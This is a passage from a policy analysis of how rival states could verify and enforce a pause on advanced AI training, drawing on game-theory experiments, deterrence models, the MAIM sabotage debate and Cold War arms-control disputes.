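| Share of players with forgiving strategies | 46% | 53% | 45% |

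People with private signals cooperated as often as people who saw every move correctly, although theory suggests that private signals should do far more damage. Contrite tit-for-tat breaks down when each side has its own record of who is at fault, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model one private misreading can lead to permanent conflict.

About a fifth of the players in the private version seem to have kept a running score. They added a point for each good signal and subtracted one for each bad signal, kept the score between −2 and 2, and cooperated as long as it was not negative. After two good signals, such a player would defect only after three bad ones in a row. This rule is close to the counting of suspicious acts that Escobar and Llanes derived for very patient players. A government could keep a similar score of a rival's record under an agreement, and this would be easier to explain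 to a parliament than a lottery would be.

The table does not prove that sharing evidence helps, because the overall gap between public signals (58%) and private signals (46%) is not statistically significant. The same gap between public signals and no errors is significant, which would mean that noise increased cooperation, but an earlier experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette found that cooperation fell as noise grew. The finding that people are more lenient when monitoring is imperfect is more secure. Aoyagi and colleagues repeat it in their 2019 article and add that the change in strategies reduces the harm done by noise.

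Leniency may also explain why better private information sometimes doesn't increase cooperation. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) gave players correlated private signals, so that a player's signal gave some indication of what the partner had seen. Many players took the correlation into account, but they cooperated no more than a comparison group with independent signals, because that group was more lenient.

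### When players can see what the other side intended

If people are lenient because they cannot tell accidents from betrayal, they should be less lenient when they can. *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015) tested this by showing players both the move their partner had chosen and the move the computer had carried out. The study recruited 128 new participants, kept the 1/8 error rate and the 7/8 chance of continuing, and compared the results with the earlier Harvard data.

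| Benefit | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions shown | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 8 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Showing players their partner's intended move brought overall cooperation back to about the level of a game without errors. When a partner's intention and actual move differed, players responded to the intention 82% of the time. They also used simpler rules and were less likely to overlook a first defection, which suggests that much of the earlier leniency came from trying to guess what the partner had meant.

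With a benefit of 3, about 15% of players still punished an accidental defection as if it were deliberate. Rand and colleagues suggest that these players disliked earning less than their partner, or feared that the partner would expect retaliation and defect first. With a benefit of 8, about 19% made the opposite mistake and excused a partner who had tried to defect but cooperated by accident.

In this experiment the computer reported intentions and could not be fooled. Investigators of a treaty breach would have to rely partly on records supplied by the accused, so these results are closer to an upper limit on what an investigation could achieve.

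### Excuses and honesty

Governments can tell each other their intentions, even though they can't read each other's minds. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) studied 312 participants in Nottingham, 158 of whom sent a message with every move stating which action they had chosen. The error rate and the chance of continuing were the same as at Harvard, and the benefit of cooperation was either 1.5 times or twice its cost. Lying cost nothing, so a player who saw a defection accompanied by a claim to have cooperated had to decide whether the computer had reversed the move or the partner was lying.

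When cooperation was worth twice its cost, messages raised overall cooperation from 33% to 44%. When the benefit was lower, overall cooperation went from 25% to 21% with messages, a difference that could be due to chance, and first-round cooperation fell from 39% to 28%, which is only marginally significant. Arechar and colleagues suspect that people don't find a promise to cooperate credible when the payoffs give little reason to keep it, and that hearing one may even make them more suspicious.

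Most messages were honest, but almost all the lies came from defectors who claimed to have cooperated. At the higher benefit, only 24% of the defections accompanied by this claim were accidents. The claim was still informative, since the overall figures imply that about 10% of all defections at that benefit were accidents. At the lower benefit, only 8% of the claims were true.

Players sensibly forgave less when a partner defected and claimed innocence twice in a row. At the higher benefit, 52% forgave a defection that came with a claim of innocence if the partner had cooperated honestly in the round before. Only 16% did if the partner had also defected and claimed innocence in that round. A government that blames an engineer for a breach might similarly expect some patience the first time, but very little if it makes the same excuse again.

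Players were also more honest about later defections than about their first. At the higher benefit, they admitted to 45% of first deliberate defections and 61% of deliberate defections overall. Some of the later ones were probably punishments, and a player who is punishing someone has good reason to make that clear.

Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation Under Uncertainty*, found that a conversation before the game was enough to produce high and stable cooperation if players could see each other's moves accurately. If the signals were noisy, repeated communication during the game was important for keeping cooperation high. A 2018 version of the paper also reports that talking made players more lenient and forgiving, and that they used it to exchange private information. An AI agreement has noisy signals, so this result suggests that a good opening summit would not be enough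 to keep cooperation high.

### From volunteers to governments

The original Harvard result holds up reasonably well. Arechar and colleagues note that Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment at Caltech and got nearly the same results. But in Nottingham, when the benefit of cooperating was twice the cost and players could not send messages, people cooperated 33% of the time, compared with 49% at Harvard. Arechar and colleagues think the difference comes from the participants or from the lengths of the games. If two groups of volunteers can differ that much, these percentages are not a sound basis for predicting how the American or Chinese government would behave.

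Unlike governments, the volunteers also knew the exact error rate, because the researchers told them, so they could easily justify giving a partner the benefit of the doubt. Nobody has measured how often suspicious chip orders turn out to be false alarms, and officials who trust their intelligence reports too much will see less reason to be lenient.

Participants in Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment also learned to respond more strongly to signals as they gained experience. In their first game, they cooperated 23 to 26 percentage points more often after a good signal than after a bad one. By the last game, the difference had grown to between 51 and 59 points. They had a new partner for each game and received a full account afterwards of what had really happened. Two governments in a training pause would each have one partner and perhaps one attempt, and they might never learn which of their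 alarms were false.

Each volunteer also decided alone, and in the Harvard and Nottingham experiments a decision took less than two seconds on average. A government would take weeks and consult many people, which should reduce careless mistakes. But its leaders would have to defend their leniency against domestic opponents, which no volunteer had to do. If Downs is right that politicians tend to retaliate too readily, governments will be less lenient than the volunteers were.

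How much a government values the pause would probably matter too. At Harvard, people forgave about a third of the time when the benefit was 5 or 8 but only 18% when it was 4, although they were just as lenient. If a government thought a race carried a 20% risk of catastrophe rather than 40%, the gain from breaking out in the running example would rise from 47% to 78% of the value of restraint. That ratio is between those in the versions with benefits of 4 and 5, so such a government might still overlook a first alarm but find it harder to return to the pause after a race.

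The largest difference is in how much a player could lose. Harvard participants started with 50 points and lost 2 each time they cooperated with a defector. Each round offered the same choices and payoffs, whatever had happened before. No defection could put one player permanently ahead, so the experiments cannot show how lenient people would be if the first defection might decide the game.

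## When a missed violation cannot be reversed

The forgiving rules described so far all assume that a state that trusts wrongly can respond later. If A lets an alarm pass and B turns out to have cheated, A loses 1.9 that quarter and can retaliate in the next. But if B trained AI in secret for long enough, its systems might become so much better than A's that nothing A did afterwards would restore the balance.

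Nuclear rivals face less of this danger, because a state that has suffered a first strike can usually still hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference in a formula. A nuclear power gains by striking first only if the prize is worth more than

(cost of striking + chance of failure × damage from retaliation) ÷ chance of success,

where success means destroying the other side's arsenal before it can retaliate. Suppose that striking costs 1 and retaliation does damage of 100 (both numbers are invented). With a 90% chance of success, the prize would have to exceed about 12. With a 10% chance, it would have to exceed 910. Arsenals that can survive an attack therefore make it fairly safe to wait. In the paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, the loser has no way to strike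 back, so waiting is not safe.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would be that decisive. Capabilities may keep growing gradually, so that no country gets far ahead (they put China about six months behind the United States in 2025). A rival could steal the leading model. And nuclear powers could probably protect their arsenals well enough to keep the ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that once AI systems do AI research without human help, a developer could advance so far in a few months that a gap of that length would no longer be small. A government does not need to be sure who is right, because under the cost-ratio rule even a modest chance of permanent loss lowers the probability of guilt it should require before retaliating.

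The prospect of a decisive lead also makes an agreement harder to reach. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that some nuclear treaties rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. A state that expects to win a lasting monopoly has no similar reason to accept monitoring, which would warn its rival in time to respond.

### How much detection it takes to deter

Gan's model, which supplied the running payoffs, includes this time limit as a response window, the time between the start of a secret advance and the point at which answering it no longer helps. In the main example, A leads and B is six months behind. If A pauses and B secretly keeps training, B needs 12 months to catch up. At first, 81% of B's progress comes from picking up A's methods, but B has less left to pick up as it gets closer.

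A proposes a level of monitoring, and B accepts or refuses. If B accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then chooses whether to pause or to train in secret. Monitors uncover secret training at an average rate of v findings a month. If they do so within the window of w months, the other state resumes training and the cheat gets only the racing payoff P. Otherwise the cheat gets T. The chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−vw), so a state will comply if

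vw ≥ ln[(T − P)/(R − P)] = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

With a window of 12 months, v must be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. The chance of catching B in time is then only 32%, but that is enough to remove the gain from cheating. If B cheated, it would have a 32% chance of getting 1.0 and a 68% chance of getting 3.2, which averages 2.5, the same as it would get by complying.

This deterrence does not protect A from a government that cheats anyway, perhaps because it misjudges the odds or values control more than A supposed. Such a breakout succeeds 68% of the time. To cut that chance to 10%, A would need six times as much monitoring. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 for each monthly finding, so each state would spend 5.2 to protect a gain of 1.5 over racing. Even if both states spent the whole 1.5 on monitoring, a breakout would succeed about half the time.

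The gain of 1.5 also limits what the two states will spend, because a state that had to spend more would prefer the race. At Gan's price, that limit allows at most 0.056 findings a month, which is enough to deter cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months long.

The threat to resume training must also be believable. It is believable with the running payoffs, which assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both sides race. Gan also tried the risks implied by the AI development scenario that supplies the model's timings, which put that chance at 80%. With those risks, A would rather stay paused at the start of the pause than join the race, even after catching B in a violation, so the threat would not deter B. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A leader who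 says publicly that a race would probably kill everyone may therefore find it hard to make a believable threat to join one.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reaches a compatible result with a simpler model. It gives the existing balance of power a value of 1 and a loss or a catastrophe a value of 0. Neither side gains by defecting as long as

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × first defector's chance of winning < 1.

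If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning stays below 74%. Fast detection should keep that chance close to 50%. But if winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%, which leaves little room for a head start. If a secret advance were certain to win, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed one third to deter a state from trying it, even if winning were worth only 1.5.

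### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Both countries can keep buying chips for permitted uses during the pause. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months. Their capability gap stays the same, but B could close it faster with each month of the pause.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
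|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both states would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The window reaches its minimum of 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which the agreement can no longer hold. Plan A, the scenario Gan sets out to test, calls for a five-year pause.

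Monitors could meet a fixed deadline for detection and still find a breach too late. Suppose the treaty requires them to find any breach within a year, which matches the window at the start. If B begins training at month 12 and monitors find out ten months later, they have met the deadline, but B passed A more than a month before they found out.

The date of 18.9 months depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured.

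| Change to the main example | Last month at which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A needs one month to restart training | 14.8 |
| A needs two months to restart training | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| A would win 55% of control in a race, rather than half | 10.8 |
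| B has as much computing power as A but is still six months behind | Never |
| The two are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The treaty also commits both to the same safety research | 25.5 |

(At half the cost, the agreement holds until so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that a breakout could not succeed before it ended.)

For two close competitors, equal computing power is the most worrying case, because B would catch up in 4.4 months without relying on A's methods. Cheaper monitoring helps most here, since halving its cost would allow the two to start an agreement. How long AI takes to advance matters much less. When Gan doubled the time for full-speed development from 18 months to 36, the last date moved only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

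Gan counts B as having won once it overtakes A, but in the same simulation A is still first to reach the final milestone, AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Even if B trains in secret from the first day and A waits the full 36 months, A restarts with far more research capacity and reaches that milestone at month 39.6. The time B takes to overtake A therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because B could use it against A before A reaches the milestone. A government that doubts a temporary lead is valuable has much more time to investigate an alarm.

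### What false findings do to the agreement

Gan's model leaves out false findings. A rough calculation that uses Gan's payoffs, but is not Gan's own, shows how much they could matter.

Suppose monitors report a breach that never happened at an average rate of 1% a month, and each such report ends the agreement for good. A 36-month pause then survives with a probability of e^(−0.36), or about 70%. If a pause that collapses is worth no more than a race from the start, the expected gain from cooperation falls from 1.5 to about 1.05, before either state has paid for monitoring. (This is somewhat too harsh, since the months before the collapse would have produced some useful safety research.)

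The loss affects both of Gan's conditions. Neither state will now spend more than 1.05 on monitoring. Each also has less reason to comply, because a complying state needs the agreement to last 36 months to collect its full reward, while a cheating state needs only 12. If we include false findings in the deterrence condition, the monitoring needed at the start rises from 0.032 to 0.052 findings a month. That level costs 1.40, which is more than either state will spend, so an agreement that could have held for 18.9 months can no longer begin.

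On these assumptions, the two states could tolerate one false finding about every 13 years. The imaginary detector produces one every 25 years at its strict setting and one every five years at its middle setting, so only the strict setting would be acceptable. The calculation also assumes that the rate of false findings does not depend on the amount of monitoring. In practice, more monitoring would probably produce more false findings, and the shrinking window requires twice as much monitoring by month 24.

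Most findings would also be false. If A thinks there is a 2% chance that B is cheating, a finding in the first month is true only about 8% of the time. The harm from false findings depends on how A responds. The calculation rests on the assumption that one false finding destroys the agreement, but if a quick check cleared nine out of ten false findings before anyone retaliated, the expected gain would be about 1.45.

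### Sabotage as retaliation

Resuming training won't help A much if B is already too far ahead. A could instead try to stop B's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence based on this threat. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that bids for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished.

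"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of increasingly drastic steps. They start with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run or making chips fail more often, then escalate to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres and power plants, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper argues that the great powers are already in this situation, because large data centres are easy to attack and very hard to protect. It doubts that a voluntary pause would work, since each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on. It argues that the threat of sabotage would instead give states the leverage to demand inspections.

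Sabotage gives A more time to respond to a breach it missed at first than resuming training does. It could still work after B has overtaken A, as long as B has not yet started using its new system. The critics doubt that governments would know when to use sabotage, and that it would stop a determined rival.

Arnold explains in AI Frontiers how both kinds of error push governments towards attacking. A state that misses a rival's real breakthrough could lose its independence, so an uncertain government may prefer to strike on weak evidence, such as a misread chip purchase. Its rival can foresee this and has a reason to strike first. A state that expects sabotage will also want to look less advanced than it is, and Arnold expects it to spread false information to do so, which would increase missed detections. Spying on a rival's progress can also look like an attempt to steal its technology.

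*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is mainly about red lines. MIRI favours halting the development of the most advanced AI. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI thinks this is too late, because such research could move too fast for anyone to respond. It is also easy to miss a state crossing this line, since AI does a little more of the research with each new model. If A moved the line back to cover any model that might be able to do such research, there would be false alarms, because many ordinary coding models would cross it.

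MIRI also finds the proposal circular. A is supposed to gain the right to inspect B's data centres by threatening sabotage, but without inspections A cannot tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI would prefer to draw the line at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. This would reduce both missed violations and false alarms, because a large cluster is easier to find than an automated research programme, and if the treaty banned large clusters outright, A would not have to guess what one was for. However, everyone would also have to give up the ordinary uses of such clusters.

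Wildeford and Delaney focus on escalation. A nuclear launch is unmistakable and the victim knows who is responsible, but nothing in AI development is as clear. Most people also regard training a model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might reasonably choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war, and then their threat of sabotage would not be believable.

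Sabotage might not work either. MIRI points out that developers who discover tampering can restore an earlier copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed both down but never stopped either. MIRI expects that if sabotage only causes delay, states will also threaten targets outside AI, which is more dangerous.

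### The reply to the critics

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would attack on bad evidence anyway, and that a system with agreed steps and better monitoring would make this less likely. This is a good answer if the alternative is an unrestricted race, but a weaker one if it is a working pause, in which a false alarm need not lead to an attack. A could respond by resuming training, and each side would then lose 1.5 a quarter, but nothing would be destroyed.

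They also argue that there would be time to act, because most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years. The length of this window matters for missed detections. Under Gan's condition, if the window were three weeks, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost each state about 15, ten times what it gains from the agreement. Spies planning sabotage would also have only three weeks.

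Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the complaint about red lines by arguing that even vague ones can deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and its rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. But a state that blacks out another country's power grid knows it has carried out an attack, whereas B might buy chips for its hospitals without realising that A's leaders would think it had crossed a red line. Vagueness may therefore discourage deliberate breaches while making false alarms more common.

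The ladder is their best protection against false alarms. A can begin with a mild step, which warns B and gives it a chance to explain or back down. But if A tried four steps and gave each one six weeks to work, it would use up five and a half months, almost the whole window at month 24.

Hendrycks and Khoja are least convincing on attribution. Wildeford and Delaney object that it can be hard to tell who is behind a cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter, because the risk of sabotage deters a state whether or not it can identify the saboteur. That may be true of a state that is cheating. But if B has complied and its chips start failing, it may not know that A has accused it of anything, so it cannot show A the mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues even count the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage, since it gives saboteurs cover. But that unpredictability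 also means B could blame A for an ordinary technical failure, which would be a new kind of false alarm.

### Which responses a government can undo

When A is unsure whether B broke the agreement, A would ideally choose a response that it could withdraw if B turned out to be innocent and that would still work if B were guilty.

| Response | If B complied | If B cheated |
|---|---|---|
| More inspection | A can end it, but cannot unlearn B's secrets | It may expose the breach but does not stop it |
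| Suspended chip trade | Trade can resume, though B may have found other suppliers | It slows B a little |
| Switching off missing chips | A can switch them back on | It stops them, if B cannot get round the mechanism |
| Resumed training | A can stop training, but the new models and knowledge remain | It restores the balance only within the response window |
| Sabotage | A cannot undo the damage or the resulting hostility | It may stop B or only delay it |

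Extra inspection is the easiest response to withdraw. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a state caught in a small breach could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust, and an innocent state could do the same to clear itself. But as Daley explains, the access that reassures one side can also reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in a later crisis. If A wanted B's secrets, it might even welcome false alarms as grounds for more inspection.

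Suspending chip sales costs both sides money, but they can resume trade later. The suspension would probably delay B only slightly. In Gan's simulations, halving the growth of B's research capacity lengthens the time B needs to catch up from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the rate at which B picks up A's methods lengthens it to 14.9, so after an alarm A may do better to tighten security at its own laboratories. B has little reason to object to that, and A can relax the measures at any time.

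A more precise tool would be a chip that works only with a regularly renewed licence. Suppose B says it has lost 10,000 chips, and A suspects they are in a secret data centre. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes refusing licences to the missing chips. If B has hidden them, they stop working, and if B really has lost them, it is no worse off. Few other responses work as well in both cases. But the chips would need the mechanism before they went missing, and a state that had found a way round it would gain a dangerous advantage over rivals that had not.

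Resuming training becomes harder to reverse as a pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing. This is a problem for the fixed-length punishments discussed earlier, which depend on its being reversible. At the start of Gan's pause, full-speed development would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. By month 24, the same progress would take about six and a half months. The two-quarter race needed to deter cheating in the strict setting would take both sides almost all the way to the systems they had agreed not to build. Even a single quarter would bring as much progress as nearly ten months at the start. A treaty with fixed punishments would have to shorten them as the pause went on, or limit the computing power each side could use during a retaliatory race.

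The acts of sabotage that are easiest to undo are also the least effective. If A corrupts a training run, B can restore a saved copy, so the attack does limited damage if B is innocent but causes only a limited delay if B has broken the agreement. A missile strike on a data centre does lasting damage in either case, and an innocent B would have strong reason to retaliate.

Hendrycks and colleagues also put the theft of a rival's model on their ladder. Unlike the other forms of sabotage, theft could restore the balance even after the response window has closed, because A would have a copy of the model B built when it broke out. If B has complied, there is no secret model to steal, and A learns that its alarm was false, although B may discover the intrusion. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. But a successful theft would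 leave two states with a system that the agreement was meant to prevent.

A would naturally start with responses it can withdraw, but every week spent on them uses up part of the response window. In Gan's main example, each month A needs before it can restart training makes the agreement end about four months earlier. At that rate, a treaty that allowed a week for checking an alarm would end about a month earlier.

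## Consultation and inspection before retaliation

When an alarm goes off, A can ask B for an explanation or ask to inspect the site, instead of resuming training or ignoring the alarm. The alarm is then the first test and the query or inspection is the second, and A retaliates only if B fails both.

At its middle setting, the imaginary detector gives a false alarm in 5% of quarterly reviews. Suppose inspectors visit B after each alarm, and that they wrongly find against a complying state 10% of the time and recognise a real violation 90% of the time (both figures are invented). If the two tests err independently, a complying B fails both in 0.5% of reviews (0.05 × 0.10). A would then retaliate by mistake once in 50 years on average, compared with once in five years without inspections.

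Inspection also misses some violations. The detector catches 64% of violations and the inspectors confirm 90% of those, so A retaliates against only 57%. That is still better than reaching the same 0.5% by raising the alarm threshold, which would have caught only 28%.

| What A requires before retaliating | Mistaken retaliation per quarter | Violations answered per quarter | Chance that B is guilty when A retaliates | Average time between inspections of an innocent B |
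|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle alarm | 5% | 64% | 21% | No inspections |
| Strict alarm | 1% | 37% | 43% | No inspections |
| Middle alarm and failed inspection | 0.5% | 57% | 70% | 5 years |
| Lax alarm and failed inspection | 1.6% | 76% | 49% | 19 months |

(The fourth column again assumes that B cheats in 2% of quarters.)

An alarm can be much more sensitive if it leads only to a question than if it leads straight to a race. The lax alarm followed by an inspection makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the middle alarm alone, but B has to accept inspectors about every year and a half.

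Even after a middle alarm and an inspection that finds a violation, the chance of guilt is 70%, below the 79% that A needed when a mistaken race and an unanswered violation would last equally long. If inspectors wrongly found violations in only 5% of complying states, the chance would rise to 82%. An inspection that finds nothing is also useful because it lowers A's suspicion from 21% to just under 3%, close to where it was before the alarm.

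B has almost as much reason to comply as before. Cheating raises a state's chance of being punished by 0.57 instead of 0.59, so the threat of one quarter of racing is still enough to deter cheating. By the earlier formula for punishments of limited length, each state would lose about 0.006 a quarter to false alarms instead of 0.06.

All of this depends on the two tests making different mistakes. Inspectors might judge B's chips against the same outdated reference recordings that set off the alarm. If 30% of false alarms had a cause like this, certain to mislead the inspectors too, mistaken retaliation would rise from 0.5% to about 1.9% a quarter, or once every 13 or 14 years. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as staff interviews if a power reading raised the alarm.

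Inspections also take time, even under a fairly fast formal procedure like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. A member has ten days to answer a request for clarification. Another member can then demand a challenge inspection, held at short notice at a place the accuser chooses. The inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice, may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country before they get access, and then have 84 hours to inspect the site. In sequence, these steps take about 18 days.

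Suppose B starts secret training just after a quarterly review. With the middle alarm alone, A would catch it after 4.7 months on average. Adding the inspection raises the average to 5.8 months, partly because of the 18 days and partly because a violator that passes an inspection can't be caught until the next alarm. That would be quick enough at the start of Gan's pause, when the response window is 12 months, but not by month 24, when the window is 5.7 months.

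### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to deal with disputed evidence, as part of their first agreements on strategic arms. It met privately in Geneva at least twice a year, and either side could raise questions about the other's compliance. Neither side had a right to inspect the other's territory, so a second check of a suspected violation consisted of the other side's answer and later satellite observations.

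In 1978 the US State Department sent Congress an account of the commission's first years. In one case, American satellites found in 1973 that the Soviet Union was digging new silos at its missile fields. New missile launchers would have broken the agreement, but the Soviet side said the silos would house launch-control equipment. The United States kept watching and closed the matter in 1977, after deciding that the explanation was true. Nobody retaliated during the roughly four years it took to clear up this false alarm.

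Another dispute ended without anyone settling who was right. In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that a Soviet air-defence radar was tracking long-range missiles in flight, which could have been a forbidden test of a missile defence. When the Americans raised it, the Soviet side denied any violation, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. If B quietly stops its suspicious behaviour, that may be nearly as good for A as a confession, and B's leaders would find it easier than confessing.

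The commission also handled an admitted breach. In 1976 the Soviet Union acknowledged that it had not dismantled 41 old missile launchers by the agreed date. It promised to finish by June, and accepted an American demand that no more submarines carrying replacement missiles begin sea trials until it had finished. It kept both promises. This is close to the contrite rule described earlier, because the penalty was proportionate to the breach and ended once the Soviet Union had corrected it.

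Both sides made complaints. The Soviet Union objected to shelters that the US Air Force had placed over its missile silos during construction, because they could hide what was going on underneath. The United States said the shelters kept out the weather, but in 1977 it cut their size by about half. A state that is keeping to an agreement can often make its compliance easier to check without giving up much.

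The commission was much less popular in the next decade. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, compared it in 1985 to a carpet under which Soviet violations were swept. Its privacy allowed each side to back down without embarrassment, but also kept the public from knowing whether suspected violations were being handled patiently or neglected.

### Soviet nuclear tests and the 150-kiloton limit

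In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. They did not ratify the treaty until 1990, but both said they would respect the limit. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded abroad. Some estimates were above 150 kilotons, and from 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of a "likely violation".

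Much of the problem was geological. The analysts knew what seismic magnitude a given yield produced at the American test site in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on colder, older rock that transmits seismic waves better. A Soviet explosion therefore registered as bigger at a distance than an American one of the same size.

A small difference in magnitude makes a large difference in yield. Roughly,

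magnitude = constant + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield).

Seismologists came to accept that the Kazakh rock adds about 0.35 to the magnitude. At that value, an analyst who used the Nevada formula unchanged would overstate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or 2.9, so a lawful test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440. Correcting for only half of the difference would still give an estimate of about 257 kilotons.

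More seismic stations would not have exposed this error, because every station's reading went through the same formula. The CIA changed its method in 1986 and lowered its estimates. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, concluded in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

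That summer the two countries also tried a way of measuring yield that had different weaknesses. Each invited the other's scientists to measure one of its explosions using a cable in a nearby hole. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed of the crushing gives the yield without any assumption about rock thousands of kilometres away. New verification rules followed in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. The United States had kept to the limit throughout, so the accusation did political damage but never led to a round of tests above the limit.

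### A tremor under the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997, seismometers detected a small tremor of magnitude 3.5 or less near the Russian Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. American intelligence had recently noticed activity at Russia's nuclear test site there. Russia and the United States had both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the year before. Some US officials suspected a secret test, and the story was in the newspapers before the end of the month. The United States asked Russia for an explanation, and Russia said the tremor was an earthquake.

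Seismologists then looked more closely at the tremor's origin and placed it under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. In early November the CIA announced that a panel of outside experts thought the tremor was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the activity on Novaya Zemlya.

The two pieces of evidence had looked strong because they coincided, and the more accurate location removed the reason to connect them. No visit was needed, and nobody could have demanded one, because the treaty's inspection rules apply only once it is in force. The check took under three months, and neither country resumed nuclear testing. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 after a debate in which opponents argued that small tests could go undetected. Russia ratified it in 2000.

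### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Consultation after a true alarm was much slower. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, so that they could not easily guide a defence of the interior. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across thousands of kilometres of Soviet land. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking satellites, which the treaty permitted.

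The United States raised the issue of the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission that autumn and formally declared it a violation in 1985. In 1987 the Soviet Union let a group of American congressmen visit the radar. They found it unfinished and thought it poorly suited to directing a missile defence. The visit was reassuring about the radar's purpose, but the radar was a violation because of its location and the direction it faced, which the satellites had already shown.

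Moscow stopped construction later in 1987. The United States said the following year that it would not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar came down. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle it, and a month later he admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the ABM Treaty.

Six years passed between the photograph and the admission. The treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002, and the two countries signed major new arms agreements in 1987 and 1991. But in 1986 Reagan abandoned the limits of the unratified SALT II treaty on strategic weapons, citing Soviet violations, including the radar, as part of the reason.

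Patience was fairly safe at Krasnoyarsk because the radar was slow to build and easy to watch, and one radar would not have made a national missile defence. A secret training run has none of these features, so if A spent six years asking B about a hidden data centre, the answer would come too late to matter.

### Who could ask for an inspection

AI proposals borrow much from this history but aim for a faster process. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists challenge inspections among the ways to find hidden chips, alongside supply-chain records, power monitoring and whistleblowers. An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and each of the two could also verify compliance independently.

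The proposal would make inspectors' work easier by banning any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Finding 1,000 chips in an undeclared building would then prove a breach. The ban would probably make inspections more accurate than any improvement in instruments could, although nobody has tested how well inspectors would find groups as small as 16 chips.

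If diplomacy and economic sanctions failed, members could disrupt the offending project. The proposal also acknowledges that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. An inconclusive inspection of B would leave A in that position.

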